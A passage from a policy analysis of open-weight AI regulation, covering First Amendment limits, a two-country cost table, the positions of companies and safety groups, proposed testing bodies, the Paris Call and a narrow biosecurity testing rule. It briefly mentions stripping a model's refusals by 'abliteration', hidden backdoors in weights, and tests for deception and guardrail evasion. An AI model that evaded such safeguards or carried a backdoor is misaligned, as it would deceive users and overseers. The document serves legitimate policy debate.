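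MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach foreign companies and data centres, which is one reason he wants shared rules with China. The two countries already cooperate against child pornography networks and scam centres.

### The First Amendment question

A rule that stops an American from publishing weights might violate the First Amendment. The closest precedent also concerned an export control. The government told Peter Junger, a law professor, that he needed a licence to post some encryption programs on his website. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that judges could consider what the code does when deciding whether a restriction is justified.

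It isn't clear that weights deserve the same protection. People don't read them to learn the developer's opinions, so weights look more like a machine than an essay. But researchers do study them, and publishing them is one way to share a discovery. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question open and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme in case a court decides that weights are speech.

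The Supreme Court described such protections in a 1965 case about film censorship. A censor had to decide quickly, a court had to be able to review the decision promptly, and the censor had to prove that the film was unlawful. A 30-day review of a model might meet these requirements, but a secret threshold probably wouldn't, because a developer can't challenge a test it isn't allowed to see.

Chinese companies operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, but their American users do. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred the post office from delivering foreign communist propaganda unless the recipient asked for it. Americans who want to download Kimi could cite that case, though a court might well treat a model that can be used for hacking differently from a pamphlet. Limits on chips and government purchasing raise fewer First Amendment problems because they don't stop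 anyone from publishing or reading.

### Countries that rely on foreign models

Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate. They choose between renting closed models, mostly from American companies, and downloading open ones, mostly from Chinese companies. Singapore used Qwen as the base for a model in its national AI programme, and use of Chinese open models has grown quickly in Africa and Latin America. At the Shanghai conference, 29 countries became founding members of a new World AI Cooperation Organization, through which China promises to help poorer countries get access to AI.

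*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) connects bans on open weights with digital sovereignty, a country's ability to control the technology it depends on. The June order against Anthropic shows why governments care about this, since foreign customers lost both models through a decision in Washington they could not influence.

Downloading a model doesn't make a country independent. The country still needs chips, and the November rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. It also needs the next model, which China could decide not to release. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects countries that accept China's free models to accept its technical standards and rules too.

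If China and the United States both stopped publishing strong models, countries that rely on those models would lose their cheapest route to advanced AI without having a say in the decision. They would also be safer from attacks that the models made possible. A hospital in Nairobi with old software and no security staff might gain more from the restriction than a bank in New York.

### When one country restricts a model and another publishes it

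Suppose two countries, A and B, have equally good models with strong hacking skills. Once either model is public, criminals attack eight more hospitals a year in A, at a cost of $10 million per hospital. The public model also saves 2,500 of A's companies $20,000 a year each, or $50 million in total. A bans its own developer from publishing its model and bans its websites and cloud providers from offering B's model, but B's developer publishes.

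Gangs abroad commit six of the eight extra attacks, and A's ban doesn't affect them. Gangs at home commit the other two, and the ban prevents one. Country A's yearly results would be:

| Policy | Damage to A's hospitals | Savings for A's companies | Net result for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries allow the model | $80 million | $50 million | −$30 million |
| Only A restricts it | $70 million | $0 | −$70 million |
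| Both restrict it | $0 | $0 | $0 |

When only A restricts the model, its hospitals still face nearly all the risk, and its companies lose the whole benefit. B's companies keep their savings, and B's developer wins the customers that A's developer gave up. If B was behind, A gains some time. A three-month delay would prevent two attacks in the first year and save $20 million, which is less than A loses by restricting the model.

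With these figures, A should restrict the model if B does, and allow it if B doesn't. If B has the same costs and benefits, neither country has a reason to break an agreement it trusts the other to keep. But if publishing also brings B foreign customers and influence worth $60 million a year, B gains $30 million by publishing, even though its own hospitals suffer. The House committee believes China is in roughly this position, and describes open release as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent.

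The case for a ban is stronger for a model that helps people start a pandemic. If a ban in A alone lowered the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people by one in 100,000, it would save an average of 300 lives a year. Few companies need such a model, so A would give up little. B would also have a strong reason to join the ban, because a virus released in A would soon reach B's cities.

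An agreement not to publish model weights would be easier to check than a limit on secret training, since anyone can see when weights appear online. But by then people would already be downloading them, so each country would also need to inspect the other's plans before release or trust the other's developers to wait.

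## Where open-source and safety advocates agree, and where agreement ends

Countries will struggle to agree on rules for open weights while their own companies and campaigners are still arguing about them. The two sides of that argument disagree about less than they seem to. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that Nvidia and Anthropic opposed such bans within days of each other in July 2026. But people on the two sides often endorse the same phrase and mean different policies by it.

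### Seven proposals and six parties

The best-known statement from supporters of open release is the letter that Nvidia and other companies published in July. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, takes a similar view. On 2 December it urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing benefits such as lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). BSA's *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026), an August post, makes the case at more length. In a July letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, BSA (2026) described the kind of safety law it could accept.

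Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models but signed the July letter. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, explained the company's position in September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). In July, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a testing body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Anthropic and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, are on the safety side. The think tank's researchers wrote *Beyond the Binary* and a shorter article on the same theme, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel).

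In the table, "written" means the party has stated its support or signed a statement of support. "Narrower" means it supports only part of the proposal. "Inferred" means the party hasn't taken the position outright, but its other views imply it. A dash means these documents don't cover the point.

| Proposal | Nvidia letter | BSA | Lehane for OpenAI | Hassabis | Anthropic | Petropoulos and colleagues |
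|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban on open weights as a category | Written | Written | Written | Inferred | Written | Inferred |
| No burden on small or weak models | Inferred | Written | Written | Written | Written | Inferred |
| Tests for the most capable models, open or closed | Narrower | Narrower | Narrower | Written | Written | Narrower |
| Targeted action against unlawful distillation | Written | – | Written | – | Written | – |
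| Public money for evaluation and defence | Written | Written | Written | Narrower | Written | Inferred |
| Screening of DNA orders | – | – | Written | – | – | Written |
| Better access for outside researchers | Narrower | Narrower | Narrower | Narrower | Narrower | Narrower |

Open-source and safety advocates agree most firmly in opposing a ban on open models. Hassabis never mentions a ban, but he wants open-source representatives on his testing body's board, which would make little sense if open models were illegal. Petropoulos and colleagues fear that one serious misuse could "end openness altogether", and want conditions on release partly to prevent that.

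Everyone would also exempt weak models, though they might disagree about which models are weak. BSA would apply safety rules only to models that both exceed a high computing threshold and prove dangerous in a capability test, but it doesn't suggest a number for the threshold. If Congress chose California's 10²⁶ operations, a model trained with less would escape the rules, however capable it was in virology. Anthropic's June framework would start mandatory testing at 10²⁵ operations, according to Quartz (2026).

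Amodei adopted the July letter's wording on distillation, agreeing that "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" should deal with the problem, and said he had proposed the same measure himself. Both sides could probably support a law against using thousands of fake accounts to copy a model. They would disagree about a Chinese company that paid for its access honestly, because the letter defends distillation as ordinary engineering, while Anthropic objects to large operations partly because an authoritarian state backs them.

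Support for public testing goes back at least to October 2024, when the technology trade group ITI and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) asked Congress to write the government's AI testing institute into law and fund it. Amazon, BSA, Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund signed the request. In July 2026 BSA was still asking Congress to do this for CAISI, the institute's successor. The companies behind the July letter want public investment in evaluation tools, and BSA also wants it for red-teaming tools, which testers use to find a model's weaknesses by attacking it. Hassabis expects industry to pay most of the cost of his testing body.

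DNA screening has supporters on both sides, though few of them are in the table. OpenAI endorsed a California bill, AB 1864, that would require sellers of synthetic genes, or of the machines that make them, to follow federal screening standards. Petropoulos and colleagues want stricter checks, as does Greenblatt, who would tolerate many dangerous releases. AI Frontiers, which defends open models, lists such checks among the ways to stop harm. The July letter and BSA's two statements don't mention screening, but their signatories seem unlikely to object, because it places no duty on anyone who publishes a model. Screening also works equally well whether an attacker used a downloaded model, a hosted one or a textbook.

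The groups agree least on access for researchers, although each has a proposal. The companies that signed the July letter want computing power for researchers. BSA wants a permanent National AI Research Resource, which would give students, researchers and small businesses access to AI tools. OpenAI, Hassabis and Anthropic want independent assessors to examine models. None of these proposals would necessarily let outside scientists retrain a closed model and publish their findings, which is the access needed to replace the research benefits of open weights.

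### The testing body that Hassabis proposed

In his July statement, Amodei welcomed "recent industry proposals" for testing the most capable models but didn't say which proposals he meant. Hassabis's plan fits Amodei's description almost phrase by phrase. It could cover frontier models from any country, whether open or closed, and would exempt weaker models from start-ups and universities.

Hassabis took as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. His version would work roughly like this:

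1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a score on each that makes a model "frontier-class". It updates them as models improve.
2. A developer whose model qualifies shares it up to 30 days before release. At first this is voluntary.
3. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. It also looks for deception and attempts to get around guardrails.
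4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

The body would eventually write tests that developers hadn't seen, so they couldn't train a model to pass them. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission would supervise the body, as it does FINRA.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella both praised the idea (Peers, in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*). Microsoft also signed the July letter, so at least one prominent supporter of open weights seems comfortable with a common test. But the letter's other signatories may not share Nadella's view, and the letter doesn't mention the idea.

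Hassabis doesn't make clear whether putting free weights on a website counts as deploying them in the American market. He also expects developers to help fix serious flaws found after release, but doesn't explain how this would work for open models, since developers can't fix copies that other people hold.

### What the Paris Call promises about open models

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 is the nearest thing to a joint statement from the two sides. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists signatories including Hugging Face, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which all signed the July letter, as well as Anthropic and two safety organisations, SaferAI and Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. Six governments signed on the day. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Britain,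 Japan and Sierra Leone.

One clause of the declaration deals directly with open weights. In it, developers acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration", which means editing the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. They also accept that anyone tackling this danger should preserve the benefits of open models. The clause matters because companies that publish and distribute weights have now acknowledged the risk in writing alongside their critics, but they promised no particular action. Petropoulos and colleagues say Hugging Face hosts thousands of models with their guardrails removed, and the declaration doesn't require the company to take any of them down.

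Signatories also promise to be able to shut down their models, but only where operations are "within their control". An open-weight developer can sign this honestly because it covers the developer's own servers, not copies on other people's machines. An American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, may be stricter. It would require frontier companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down advanced models in an emergency, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors. If a court applied that duty to downloaded copies, no company covered by the law could publish a frontier model's weights.

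Developers that signed the Paris Call will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of discretion. They also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so this promise means less in countries without such standards. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks force (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign it.

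### Who tests, and whether a failed test stops a release

Most of the detailed proposals would make some tests compulsory, at least eventually. They differ on who is in charge and what happens to a model that fails.

| Proposal | Who would run the tests | Effect of a failed test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent testers | The government could block or delay the release |
| Hassabis | An industry-funded body under federal supervision | None at first; later, no deployment in the US market |
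| OpenAI | CAISI, a federal agency | CAISI would recommend changes |
| Third Way | CAISI or private verifiers | No standing government veto |
| Safety groups' letter | Independent auditors | Not spelled out, but standards would be binding |

In June, OpenAI set out its plan in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). The plan would make evaluation compulsory but would not let regulators decide whether a company could release its model, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). Third Way, a centrist think tank, also wants compulsory vetting without giving officials a standing veto, though it argues that officials effectively have one already.

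If a company ignores the advice and something goes wrong, officials can still press it to withdraw a closed model. OpenAI's plan is weakest for open weights because nobody can withdraw them.

Safety groups object more to company control. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including the Future of Life Institute and Consumer Reports, told Senate leaders that the government must set binding standards because AI companies "cannot be trusted" to do it. These groups would probably reject a body that the companies funded and helped run. ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) goes further and asks for a powerful regulator outside the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

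Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that certification would be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers than for the large laboratories. Board seats for open-source representatives would help only if those representatives could outvote the companies that sell closed models, and Hassabis doesn't say how many seats they would get.

### Who has to prove what

The companies behind the July letter want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants developers to test a model before anyone decides how dangerous it is. Whether these positions conflict depends on what counts as demonstrating a harm.

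If it means an attack that has already happened, the two positions can't be reconciled, and a rule on pandemic viruses would have to wait until someone had released such a virus. If it means a test in which a model gives a beginner working instructions, both sides could accept the same evidence. It's unclear from the letter which its signatories mean. BSA comes closer to the second, since it accepts that laws may be appropriate for models whose *abilities* pose a material risk to national security.

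OpenAI has endorsed both approaches. It signed the letter in July, and in September Lehane wrote that "confidence in safety" should increasingly set the pace of AI progress, which would require developers to show that a model is safe. OpenAI may want this stricter standard only for frontier laboratories. Lehane also warned against letting safety rules become "open-weights policy by another name", and argued that most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier.

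BSA's August slogan, "Tie responsibility to conduct, not release", is harder to reconcile with the safety side's view. BSA argues that what matters is how an organisation deploys and governs a system, not how somebody else made the model available. On that view, a hospital is responsible for its own use of a model, and the developer has little to prove before publishing. The slogan alone would still allow a rule against publishing a dangerous model if doing so is careless conduct, as MacCarthy's argument implies.

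### Whether a model's nationality should matter

Hassabis and Amodei would both apply the same test to models from any country. Amodei considers whether a model comes from China irrelevant to the risk of misuse. But the secret American testing framework excludes open models, and some in Congress want to treat domestic and Chinese ones differently. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open-source models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

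The Office of Sen. Tom Cotton makes a serious argument for considering a model's country of origin. It warns that a Chinese developer could hide a backdoor, a secret way to make the model misbehave, in the weights, and that audits offer only limited assurance. It adds that defence contractors write military software with tools from Cursor, which has built a coding agent on Kimi. This is a good reason to keep some models out of military systems. But a backdoor mainly threatens the people who use the model, so the risk doesn't justify exempting an American model from release restrictions if it would help a stranger make a virus.

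The July letter emphasises American leadership but doesn't ask for that exemption. Its signatories oppose "premature restrictions" on open models generally, so they might accept equal treatment if the test were narrow enough.

### Whether a rule is worth having if other countries stay out

Amodei thinks testing has to be global to be effective. Hassabis and OpenAI would start in the United States and hope that other countries follow. According to Axios, Altman has proposed an American-led forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. The companies behind the July letter fear that restrictions will "drive innovation overseas".

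Market access gives the United States less influence over free downloads than over paid services, because a Chinese company can post weights without selling anything to an American. The United States still has some influence, since Z.ai wants American users and might agree to a test if American cloud providers and websites refused to host untested models.

This would work best if the test rarely stopped a release. A company that expects to pass has little to lose by taking part, but one that expects to fail can publish at home and do without American customers. A rule covering every model that is good at hacking would therefore be harder to extend abroad than one covering only the worst biological risks, which China also has reason to fear.

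### The narrowest rule both sides could accept

A compromise has to meet the conditions each side has put in writing. Supporters of open release insist that a law must not ban a category of models, burden less capable ones or rest on imagined dangers. Safety groups told senators that binding government standards were the minimum. A law that only required developers to publish their test results would fall short, because a developer could announce a terrible result and release the weights the same day.

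The narrowest rule that seems to meet all these conditions would work as follows:

1. A government agency publishes a test for whether a model significantly helps people make a pandemic virus, along with the result that counts as a failure. Only frontier-class models have to take it, whatever their country of origin.
2. Independent testers get 30 days with the model. If the developer plans to publish the weights, they switch off its guardrails and try to retrain it.
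3. The testers have to show that the model fails. If they miss the deadline, the release goes ahead.
4. The developer of a model that fails can't offer the dangerous help to the general public. It can host the model behind filters that work, or remove the knowledge, pass a second test and publish the weights.
5. The developer can appeal to a court, which has to decide quickly.

No party has endorsed this combination, and the claim that it fits their principles is an inference. The rule withholds a dangerous ability but leaves open weights legal. It places the same duty on open and closed developers, although open ones have fewer ways to meet it. BSA has accepted that a law might target expert-level help with biological weapons. The rule also resolves the dispute over proof by counting a failed test as a demonstrated harm, which some of the July letter's signatories may not accept.

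OpenAI would have to give up its view that regulators shouldn't decide on releases. It might, since Lehane promised to support serious proposals even if the company would have designed them differently. Xe Iaso, who considers mandatory testing a ban in practice, would presumably still object.

Disagreement over state law could also break up the coalition. BSA wants a federal standard to override state rules, while Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies want states to remain free to pass stricter ones. Congress could leave the question out of the bill, but state rules would then remain in force, and BSA considers overriding them a priority.

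Many safety advocates would find the rule too weak. GLM-5.3's hacking skills would not have been grounds for delaying its release, so hospitals would have faced the same attacks. Amodei wants tests for hacking and alignment as well, and ControlAI wants nobody to build superintelligent AI. Cotton could object that a Chinese model with a hidden backdoor might pass.

Greenblatt might object that the rule is too strict, since it would block releases he would tolerate for the sake of safety research. But he might lose little under it, because a model without advanced virology is still useful for most of that research, and he has urged companies to filter virology out of their training data.
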